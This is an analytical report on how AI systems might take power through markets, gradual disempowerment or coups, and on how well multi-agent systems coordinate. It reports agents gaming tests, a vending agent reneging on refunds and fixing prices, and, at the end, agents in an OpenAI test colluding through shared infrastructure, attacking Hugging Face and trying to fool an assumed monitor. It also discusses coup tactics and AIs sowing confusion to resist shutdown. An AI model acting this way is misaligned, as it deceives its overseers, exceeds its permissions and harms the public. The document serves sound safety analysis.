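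In Stockholm, a Gemini-based agent called Mona set up a café. It arranged the electricity, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the café took in $5,700 in its first weeks, while Mona spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. It ordered too much bread on some days, and on others ordered it too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. Some of the spending was for setup, but the café was still not making a profit in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that running the AI often cost as much as the day's revenue or more.

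Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, is more positive. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that he doubts humans could run the vending machine much better, and that AI might be about two years from running a company like Walmart. His company sells this kind of automation, so the claim needs independent checking. He also said the agents do well with one task but worse with many at once. When about 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to one agent, it lost track of orders, recorded some items as bought when they were not, and ordered everything the night before the event.

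AI agents get better financial results in simulations. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending business for a year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average in February 2026. It also promised refunds that it did not pay and arranged with rival agents to fix prices. This sixteenfold return is far above anything in the growth table, but it could not continue for long because a vending machine has a limited number of customers.

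These experiments were small and did not compare the agents with human managers. Rent on the San Francisco shop is $7,500 a month, and a new human manager might have lost money there too. The experiments were also partly public demonstrations, with customers who enjoyed tricking the agent. Still, they provide no evidence that an agent of 2026 could turn a modest sum into a fortune by running ordinary businesses. The agents also relied on people to sign leases, employ staff and rescue them from mistakes. Trading, hacking or fraud might pay better, since they are done on computers.

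### Christiano's two failures

The unplanned version does not require AI systems to get rich, because people give them control. Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like" (2019) describes two ways this could go wrong.

The first begins with the difference between what people can measure and what they actually want. A city wants less crime, but reported crime is easier to measure. An AI that learns to reduce reports might prevent some crimes but also discourage victims from calling the police. Similarly, companies track profit as a stand-in for useful products, and governments track how satisfied people say they are.

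At first, the measures improve along with progress toward the goals, and society gets richer. People correct the failures they notice by adding new measures, which the AI systems then learn to satisfy in subtler ways. As the systems improve, people find it harder to tell real success from the appearance of success, partly because their information also comes from AI. Eventually, without any clear turning point, human reasoning comes to have little effect on where society is heading.

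The second failure Christiano describes involves systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training tests many variations of a model and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence has good reason to score well, because people give more responsibility to systems that please them. Good behaviour in training therefore does not distinguish it from a system that is trying to help. Inspectors can catch clumsy cases, but that may leave the systems that hide their motives best.

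Such systems would behave well while people could still punish them. A war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack might then disrupt human control, leaving each system better off looking after itself than following orders. Many could stop obeying at the same time without agreeing to, because they would all be responding to the same event. This part of the scenario requires far less coordination than Karnofsky's, but it assumes that most of the important systems have similar hidden motives.

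### How gradual disempowerment would work

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even if no AI system sought power. They say economies and states serve people for two reasons. First, people steer them deliberately by voting, shopping and going on strike. Second, economies and states need human work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to work. AI could weaken the second reason, which Kulveit and colleagues think is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed human work.

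In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. So most production is done by people and serves people. If AI did the work, wages would fall, people would have less to spend, and firms would have less reason to make what people want.

*The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, from CBS News, illustrates the pressure on firms with an imaginary hammer factory. The owner knows the workers' families and does not want to dismiss anyone. Then a competitor buys robots that make hammers more cheaply, and most customers buy the cheapest hammer. The owner must automate or close, and faces the same choice about management once AI makes decisions faster and better than people do.

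Kulveit and colleagues describe several other pressures to replace human workers with AI. A firm can copy an AI worker in minutes but needs years to train a person. Laws on minimum wages, safety and payroll taxes make human workers more expensive, while few comparable rules apply to AI. If young people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which increases the need for AI to do the work.

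"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich through shares or state payments but control a shrinking part of an economy that mostly serves the purposes of AI systems. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities, even though total output is higher than ever.

States might change in a similar way. Jan Kulveit told CBS News that governments need citizens to pay taxes and fight in the army. He compares a state that lives on AI profits to today's oil states, which tend to be authoritarian because they do not rely on taxing most of their people. Companies enriched by AI could also push laws and public opinion towards more automation. As a result, people may not be able to use politics to repair the economy.

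### Would owners, voters or rival AIs keep control?

An AI that manages a company still works for its shareholders, who can replace it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for close supervision, and that firms that insist on close supervision will lose to those that don't. This argument is stronger for daily decisions than for ownership. Shareholders already leave thousands of decisions to managers they rarely see, and can still dismiss those managers over bad results. They would lose this power if the only reports they could understand came from the AI itself, or if every available replacement behaved the same way.

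If the owners kept control, the result might be a few very rich people whose AI systems obeyed them. Most people could be as powerless as they would be after an AI takeover, but this would not be one. A fall in workers' share of national income would therefore support only part of the argument. Stronger evidence would be owners who tried to overrule their AI systems and failed, or who stopped trying because overruling them always cost money.

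Voters could also require every company to keep people in charge. Careful firms would then no longer be at a disadvantage against domestic competitors, though they would still face competition from abroad. Norway is an encouraging exception among oil states, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norwegians still staff its police, army and oil industry, so it does not show what happens when a state no longer needs its people for such work.

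Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises the broader objection that gradual scenarios, including Kasirzadeh's, count only the feedback that makes things worse. People form movements, fight over new technology and act on what they expect, much as depositors can ruin a healthy bank because they believe it will fail. Fear of losing control to AI could produce strikes, bans or serious conflict well before AI was able to take over. A gradual takeover without resistance does seem unlikely, but resistance can fail, and a country in conflict might automate its army and police faster. Jedlička's argument therefore suggests that the unplanned path is less predictable, more than that it is safe.

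Finally, AI systems would compete with one another, and firms that wanted human customers would still have to please them, but this helps people only as long as they have money or votes that the competitors want. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that a lasting balance among several powerful AI systems would also be bad for people's influence and access to resources. Competition itself pushes people out in the unplanned version, but it makes the planned version harder, because one group of AI systems could gain by exposing another group's hidden property to the authorities.

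### Letting markets do the planning

Takeover by accumulation requires an economy that keeps supplying food, power, chips and repairs throughout, but the AI systems do not have to organise this themselves. The Stockholm agent could not bake, but it opened an account with a bakery, whose own suppliers provided the flour and ovens. It also advertised for baristas who knew how to make coffee. The agent did not understand how much bread its customers would eat, but that is a much smaller problem than planning Sweden's food supply.

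Hayek's argument about prices limits an AI that wants to plan an economy more than one that wants to own part of it, because an owner can respond to prices as any other buyer does. Its human workers would also supply local and tacit knowledge, and most would never need to know who ultimately owned their employer.

| | Planned accumulation | Unplanned loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Many AI copies and some human allies | Most firms and governments, with no common plan |
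| Variety of inputs | Almost everything, bought on markets | Almost everything, bought on markets |
| Local knowledge | Employees and suppliers have it | Employees have it until AI replaces them |
| Human cooperation | Millions of people doing paid work, and a few who know the aim | Nearly everyone, for ordinary reasons |
| Secrecy | Years or decades, for both motives and ownership | None |
| Upkeep afterwards | The existing economy continues | The existing economy continues |

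Very large owners can leave the companies they own to run themselves. The three biggest American index fund managers together hold around a fifth of the shares in the country's large companies and run none of them. AI systems with half of the world's wealth could likewise leave firms to trade with one another. If they merged everything into a single organisation, they would face the knowledge problem again.

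Relying on the market leaves people with ways to resist. Workers can strike, customers can boycott and suppliers can refuse to deliver. Most importantly, a parliament could cancel the AI systems' shares with a single vote, and the factories would keep running under different owners. To secure their wealth, the AI systems would need enough influence over governments to prevent that vote, or enough force to ignore it.

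## Is seizing political power a narrow project or a broad one?

AI systems that wanted to stop a parliament from cancelling their shares could try to take over the state. The quickest way is a coup, in which people inside the state use its soldiers and offices to remove the government. A few hundred people can sometimes do this in a night. But afterwards the new rulers need officials who collect taxes, police who turn up for work and a population that mostly obeys. A coup therefore falls between a decisive strike and slow accumulation in how much coordination it demands.

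In *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968), the military strategist Edward Luttwak treats the coup as a technical problem. In his account, plotters infiltrate a small but critical part of the state and use it to cut the government off from the rest, and secrecy, speed and good intelligence decide who wins. If he is right, seizing a state is close to a narrow priority project, and a system that plans better than any general would have a large advantage.

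### Why soldiers join the side they expect to win

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh described a coup as a coordination game, in which each person has "an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He rejected the comparison with a battle, because officers on both sides belong to the same army and do not want to destroy it. He also denied that a coup works like an election in which the more popular side wins. Singh compiled a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, conducted 300 hours of interviews with participants, and studied eight cases in depth, seven in Ghana and one in the Soviet Union.

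A simplified version of the game shows why an officer might back a side he dislikes. Suppose his unit is too small to change the result. Joining a coup that fails costs him *c*, perhaps his life, and resisting a coup that succeeds costs him *g*, perhaps his career. If he puts the coup's chance of success at *p*, joining costs him (1 − p)c on average and resisting costs him pg. He does better by joining when

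p > c / (c + g).

If *c* is four times *g*, he should join only if he thinks the coup has more than an 80% chance of succeeding. The formula leaves out his politics because his choice won't change which side wins. A general whose tanks surround the palace is in a different position, since his choice may decide the result.

Plotters seize radio and television stations because a broadcast can raise *p* for every officer at once, and each officer knows the others heard it too. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, reports Singh's view that the broadcast should spend little time on the justice of the cause. It should claim that the coup has already won and that the important commanders have joined, which becomes true if enough officers believe it.

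The Soviet coup of August 1991 is Singh's best evidence against Luttwak. The plotters had the support of the top military leaders and far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed them. But Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting. The plotters began to doubt that their troops would obey, called off an attack on the parliament building at the last moment, and soon gave up.

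Singh also found that coups led by senior generals succeed more often than coups led by junior officers, and he attributes this to the generals' greater credibility. In *Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book, Sutton (2016) points out that generals also control more troops, so this result could equally support Luttwak. The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz raises a similar doubt in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. Singh credits the near-success of a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana to the plotters' control of information, but the attempt ended when loyal mid-level officers arrested them.

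Orbach, a historian of coups in Germany and Japan, objects that Singh dismisses ideology too quickly. In July 1944, German officers who had tried to kill Hitler told their colleagues that the whole army was behind them. Support vanished once Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive. In February 1936, more than a thousand Japanese soldiers occupied central Tokyo, and some undecided officers were leaning towards them until the emperor ordered the army to put down the uprising.

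These cases call for amending Singh's theory more than rejecting it. An officer who did not revere the emperor could still expect everyone else to obey him, so ideology can change *p* even for people who do not share it. The 2016 coup attempt in Turkey is harder for the theory to explain. The rebels took over a television station and announced their success, as Singh would have advised, but President Erdoğan addressed the country through a phone and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. When people have many sources of news, capturing one station is no longer enough to determine what they expect.

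### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne introduced the standard dataset on coups in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) and have kept it up to date. *coups and regimes*, a manuscript that uses the dataset, counts 491 attempts since 1950, of which about half succeeded. That is roughly one attempt per country every 25 years, though attempts cluster in certain places, such as Venezuela, which had 13 failed attempts and no successful ones.

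The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois uses a broader list. It records 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54% counting only the plots that were attempted, and 41% including the conspiracies. Nobody knows how many other plotters gave up unnoticed.

Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters wait until their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the 50% success rate mostly reflects how much risk they will accept. It does not mean that a random group of officers has an even chance of taking over a random country. By the same reasoning, an AI that expected its developers to replace it anyway might accept worse odds than human plotters would. In that case, there would be more attempts, and a smaller share would succeed.

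Capozza's model is also relevant to Karnofsky's argument that AI systems could win through their numbers. In the model, a conspirator's contribution comes from arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, and additional people with none of these contribute nothing. A few AI copies that relayed orders to an armoured division might therefore decide a coup, whereas a million that answered customer complaints would add little.

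### Governing after a coup

Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. This is a sensible way to separate successful coups from failed ones, but governing a country takes much longer.

The Kapp Putsch of March 1920, which predates Singh's data, ended even sooner. Several thousand German troops marched into Berlin, the government fled, and the civil servant Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. Senior officials ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike stopped the trains, water and electricity in the capital. He gave up after four days. In February 2021, Myanmar's army arrested the country's elected leaders in a single morning. Doctors, teachers, railway workers and bank staff then went on strike, and armed resistance followed. By late 2024 the army had lost much of the country, though it still held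 the largest cities.

Many new rulers meet much less resistance. After the Chilean coup of 1973, most officials kept working and Augusto Pinochet ruled until 1990. The plotters did not need to organise hospitals or grain imports, because the state already did. A government provides a broad range of services, but a coup leader inherits it in working order, much as an AI that buys a company inherits its staff. He loses it if enough people stop work together. His opponents face their own coordination game, because a strike may bring down the government if everyone joins, but a clerk who strikes alone loses her job.

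### How AI could remove the need for consent

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how advanced AI might change this in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They note that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can delay or leak, and workers can strike. AI that surpassed human experts in fields such as strategy, hacking and weapons design, and could control robots that replaced soldiers, would weaken all of these checks. They identify three dangers.

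- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A government might deploy military robots whose training tells them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. If the two conflicted, some of the robots might follow an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could have an AI workforce train the next models to serve him in secret. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and eventually to systems that the army buys. Auditors with weaker AI than the company's might not detect it.
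- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials might be the only people who could use the most capable systems. They could use them to plan a coup, design weapons or hack the army's machines.

An army would not have to automate completely, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other units stood aside. Davidson and colleagues also describe a coup that still relies on human soldiers. Most officers use the same AI system for strategic advice, and a group of plotters hacks it to tell every officer at once that the coup has broad support and that resistance is useless. In the formula above, this message raises *p* for the whole army, and it comes from a source that each officer consults privately and trusts more than a stranger on television.

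Applying the six-part yardstick shows how much automation would narrow the act itself.

| | Coup with human soldiers | Coup with automated forces |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | A core of plotters and perhaps a few battalions | One person or a few, with many machines |
| Variety of inputs | Weapons and vehicles that the army already has | The same, plus robots that somebody has built and supplied |
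| Local knowledge | Who commands each unit and whom they will follow | How the machines take orders and who can override them |
| Human cooperation | Some soldiers obey and most of the others stand aside | Almost none during the coup |
| Secrecy | While the plotters recruit | Possibly years, if it relies on a secret loyalty |
| Upkeep afterwards | Officials and workers keep the state running | The same, until machines replace them too |

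The narrow act depends on a long period of work by others. Factories must first build capable robots, and armies must replace enough of their soldiers with them. No army has yet done this. Davidson and colleagues also consider a faster route, in which an AI company with a huge robot workforce secretly builds its own drones, but this requires the automated industrial base that Binder expects will take years to build.

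Their proposed safeguards are meant to preserve the need for consent. Armies would buy AI from several independent developers, no single person would command enough machines for a coup, and AI systems would refuse to help with one. Outside auditors would look for secret loyalties. Publicising the rule that AI systems must refuse might also deter plotters, since officers who knew about it would have less reason to expect a coup to succeed.

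### AI systems acting for themselves

Davidson and colleagues write mainly about people who use AI to take power. If misaligned systems sought power for themselves, automation would help them in the same way, because neither an AI nor a president would need the consent of an army of machines.

They would lack the president's legal authority, however. A head of state can demand obedient robots because he already commands the army. An AI would have to hack the machines, influence their training or work through a person in office. Davidson and colleagues briefly mention the last possibility. A human leader might stage a coup using AI systems that he doesn't realise are misaligned, and hold power only until the systems took it from him. The leader, pursuing his own ambitions, would then have done most of the political work needed for the AI takeover.

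A hidden goal that arises by accident in training would also be harder to trace than a secret loyalty, because nobody would have ordered it and a search of the company's code and messages for a culprit would find nothing. But accidental goals may differ from one model to the next, whereas a loyalty to one named person gives every system the same aim. Buying systems from several developers would therefore help against both dangers, provided that the systems did not collude.

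AI systems might coordinate a takeover without negotiating. In his 2023 interview with Patel, Carl Shulman noted that many safety plans rely on AI systems to police one another. If all of them aim to take over and see an opportunity to act at the same time, none will stop the others. They would face much the same problem as Singh's officers, since rebelling is dangerous alone but may be safe if the others join. Unlike the officers, copies of one model with the same information could each predict what the others would do by considering what it would do itself, so they might not need a broadcast.

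### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto about the risk of AI takeover. In the transcript he and Wiblin published, Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and a president who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military.

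El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports a route described by an OpenAI board member, in which an AI takes control of one company, spreads across the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies, with each gain making the next one easier. Such an AI would not have to command an army at the beginning. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him as saying it could "play off humans with conflicting goals". If a government then tried to shut it down, people on the street might be unable to tell whether they were watching an AI attack or an abuse of power by the government or a technology company.

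Singh's plotters use their broadcast to try to make everyone believe the same thing, whereas Christiano's AI benefits when people believe different things, because officials who disagree about what is happening will struggle to act together. Confusion seems more useful for delaying a shutdown than for governing. A police chief who does not know whose orders are genuine may do nothing, which helps an AI that only needs time to build robots or copy itself elsewhere, but not one that needs the police to enforce its rules.

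Christiano gave several estimates, and they rest on different assumptions:

- He sees a "high risk" of AI takeover within three years.
- If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of takeover at about a coin flip. El Diario de Sonora leaves out this condition.
- He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year is closer to 10% than to 1%.
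- He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow.

If takeover within the year requires superintelligence, the last two figures imply that superintelligence would lead to takeover about 30% of the time (0.10 ÷ 0.33). This is only a rough comparison, because the 10% estimate takes some precautions into account and the one-in-three estimate does not. Christiano says he has no quantitative model and no similar past events to count. The coup data cannot fill that gap, because people carried out every coup in them.

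Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, largely agrees with Christiano but suspects that many people doubt events would escalate as Christiano describes. Christiano's argument begins with an incident like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but carried out by far more capable systems. Mowshowitz says it might stop there. An AI that had seized control of its own test scores might want nothing more or decide that going further was too risky, and people might notice in time to reverse the damage. He still thinks escalation is plausible, because an AI that had taken over its grading would have reason to protect what it had done.

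The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan is more dismissive. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk two months before the lectures, he called existential risk from AI "a made-up risk" that owes its prominence to science fiction. But Kaplan was talking about human extinction, which a takeover need not involve, and an idea's popularity in films is weak evidence about whether it could happen.

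### From persuading people to commanding institutions

An AI that relied on human allies would have to be persuasive, and the evidence for this ability is stronger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. On average, the conversations moved people's stated opinions towards the position the model argued for.

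Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring its messages to the individual made little difference. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

Commanding an army takes much more than changing individuals' opinions. Somebody who tells a researcher that they have changed their mind risks nothing and needs nobody else to agree. An officer who joins a plot, by contrast, risks prison, and his order is useless unless his subordinates carry it out. Approaching more people also makes exposure more likely. If each officer the plotters approach has a 5% chance of reporting them, approaching 20 gives a 64% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.95^20).

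An AI could reduce this risk by speaking to only a few people in important positions, and it might not have to ask them to join anything. An AI that advised a defence minister every day could recommend one general over another or exaggerate a rival's plans, and no single piece of advice would look like part of a plot. Researchers could test this by setting up a mock organisation for several weeks, giving its staff an AI adviser with a hidden aim, and seeing whether it could get them to break a rule requiring two people's approval. Experiments with strangers who meet an AI only once are a poor test of this kind of influence.

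### The conquistadors and their allies

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a modest lead in technology, combined with experience and diplomatic cunning, can be enough to conquer much larger societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, including Malacca in 1511 with a force of around 1,000. Epidemics helped the Spaniards greatly, but Kokotajlo points out that they do not explain Afonso's victories.

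Historians have long objected to the picture of a few hundred Europeans defeating an empire. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), emphasises the role of local allies. By the final siege of the Aztec capital, Cortés had fewer than 1,000 Spaniards and tens of thousands of indigenous soldiers, many from Tlaxcala, a state that had fought the Aztecs for decades. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war and also found willing allies. Much of the familiar story comes from reports to the Spanish crown by the conquerors, who wanted rewards and so had reason to play down their allies' role.

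Kokotajlo chose three successes, but other expeditions with similar weapons failed. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them survived to reach Mexico. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513. These failures suggest that the political situation an invader finds matters at least as much as his technology.

The precedent supports Christiano's claim about playing groups against one another better than it supports a narrow strike. The Tlaxcalans were fighting their own war and had good reason to think the Spaniards useful. Competing governments or companies might similarly accept help from an AI, each expecting to remain in charge. But the Spaniards still needed allies after their victory. They put a young Inca prince, Manco, on the throne to govern through him. In 1536 he raised a huge army and besieged them in Cuzco for months, and his successors held out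 in the mountains until 1572. Elsewhere, Spanish officials depended for generations on local nobles to collect tribute and organise labour. An AI that took a capital with one faction's help would depend on that faction's officials in the same way, unless it already had machines that could do their work.

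## At what kinds of task do many AI agents coordinate well?

An AI that did without human officials and workers would need copies of itself to work together on those people's jobs. In the experiments and commercial projects of 2025 and 2026, groups of AI agents did best when they could split a job into parts and have a computer check each part. They did worse when each step depended on the last, or when nobody could say in advance what a good result would look like. Nearly all of this evidence comes from work done on computers, and nobody has yet tried using a thousand agents for a physical task such as keeping a town supplied with groceries.

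### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude did this in 11 days in May. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that the company had not yet released.

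The original program had 535,496 lines in 1,448 files. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew it well would have needed about a year. The agents' work cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating each pattern in the old code, and he tried the method on three files. He then ran about 50 workflows. Most used the same loop, in which one copy of Claude did a task, two others saw only the result and looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 copies worked at once.

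Two things made the job easy to divide among agents. Bun already had tests that made more than a million checks, and they were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions. The Rust compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, also produced a list of about 16,000 errors sorted by part and file. Each agent could take a batch without consulting the others.

They still got in one another's way, and a human had to notice the problems and set the rules that fixed them. About two minutes into the first full run, agents sharing the same folder began to undo each other's unfinished work. Sumner banned the commands responsible and divided the agents among four folders. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders, so he told the reviewing copies to reject such workarounds.

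All the tests passed on 14 May, but they missed 19 known faults, mostly in code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Sumner has an interest in the project's success, though outsiders can examine the product. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched the copy of Anthropic's Claude Code on his computer, found the names of 563 Rust source files, and concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices.

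The translation was a narrow priority project in almost every respect. It had one checkable goal and one main input, and the files already contained nearly all the local knowledge it needed.

### When do extra agents help?

A clear test may not be enough to keep many agents busy. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines for roughly $20,000. They worked well in parallel while they had many small tests to pass. But compiling the core of the Linux operating system was one enormous test, so every agent hit the same error, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

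Carlini solved this by compiling most of the Linux files with an established compiler and a random selection with the new one, so that different agents ran into different errors. The builders of the Soviet Moon rocket had similar difficulty tracing the causes of its explosions.

Kim and colleagues (2025) made a more systematic comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested a single agent and four kinds of team in 180 combinations of model, team and task, with the same tools and token budget. The table gives their results for three of the four kinds of task.

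| Task | Result compared with a single agent | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 81% better, with one agent coordinating the others | Agents can study revenue, costs and markets separately |
| Searching the web | 9% better, with agents talking directly to one another | Several agents can search different places at once |
| Planning a sequence of steps in a game | 39% to 70% worse, depending on the kind of team | Each step changes what the next step has to work with |

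Teams did so badly at planning partly because messages used up tokens that a single agent could have spent on the problem. Adding agents also helped little or not at all once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. When agents worked separately and nobody compared their answers, errors multiplied about 17-fold relative to a single agent. A coordinator that checked the work limited the increase to about fourfold. These were small teams on short tasks, so the results are weak evidence of what a thousand agents would do in a week.

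*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures found in the records of seven systems into 14 types. A little over two fifths of the failures came from poor design or instructions, such as an agent ignoring its role or not knowing when to stop. About a third arose between agents. In one case, an agent knew that a login name had to be a phone number but did not tell the agent that kept entering the wrong one. The rest came from weak checks. For example, a chess program passed because it compiled, even though it accepted illegal moves.

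The models in that study are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. But Sumner's agents still made all three kinds in 2026. The agents succeeded because tests and reviewers caught most of the mistakes, and Sumner could rewrite the instructions whenever a new kind appeared.

### Work without a clear test

Research has no equivalent of Bun's million checks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked those papers' authors to mark the results. Each project had a lead agent that could delegate work to others, so the study tests open-ended work more than large numbers of agents. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments.

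The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The original authors still rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. A second attempt at one question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way.

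Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests, and finished with more than half of their model budget unused. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later found. Over about 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats, but they needed to start again with a better idea.

On Bun, the agents settled most disputes between a writer and a reviewer by running the program. Here the reviewers listed fatal flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents had no test to show which mattered. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or rejected everything, because the reviewers never saw a good paper.

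The study covered only two papers, and the judges knew that an AI had written them. The judges had also already answered the same questions in their own way. Stronger models have since appeared. But harsh marking alone can't explain the wide gap between the engineering and the research, since the agents also rated the work below the standard for acceptance in their own reports.

A similar gap appears when people write software with AI. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Someone still has to choose what to build, test it and make it work with other software. Agents might eventually do those jobs too, which would narrow the gap between code and releases,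 but they would find it harder to make people want the product.

The closest thing to a test of broad provision is a simulated market. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft Research had AI agents search, negotiate and trade on behalf of customers and businesses. The best models came close to the best possible outcome when their searches returned ideal results, but did much worse as the market grew. They also tended to accept the first offer, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

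That habit would weaken the price signals Hayek described, because a supplier who cut prices would win few extra customers unless it also answered first. Developers may be able to train the habit away. The simulation also left out physical work such as baking and delivery.

### The Hugging Face incident

No human organised the largest known case of AI agents working together. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in shared infrastructure. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

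The fullest account of how the agents cooperated is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI's own summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards.

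ExploitGym asks agents to break into a program through one particular flaw, but in an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks that flaw cannot be used. The agents began cooperating when one with an impossible task posted a message asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Most of them came to share the goal of getting a passing score on tasks they could not solve honestly.

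The agents soon divided up the work. One agent with a large budget decided to delegate, and it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that traced back to that agent. Agents set up personal mailboxes, an idea that two of them apparently had independently. They adopted words for pausing or vetoing an action, and began signing messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

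The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, as agents tried to find out from the company's servers how ExploitGym scored their answers. On 11 July, one agent confirmed a way to read files there, and within hours the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Many recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Singh's army officers also joined coups when they expected others to, but they could be executed if the coup failed, while these agents risked very little.

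Each step of the break-in gave quick feedback, because a command either worked or failed, and another agent could repeat the step and build on it. The scoring gave almost no feedback, since an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, and the group badly misjudged it. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they held back because they believed a second AI would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this second AI, although OpenAI had not set up any such check.

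More agents did not correct the mistake, because they had read the same paper about ExploitGym and drawn the same conclusion. A group of human cheats might have included someone sceptical enough to test that conclusion by submitting an answer. METR reports that the agents found no general way to fool the scoring during the period it studied. It also says it is hard to tell how much of their coordination helped and how much distracted them. But it thinks the group reached several technical milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

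Their rules also sometimes failed. One agent announced a risky action, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when nobody answered. Others ignored requests to pause, and one complained that somebody had overwritten its files.

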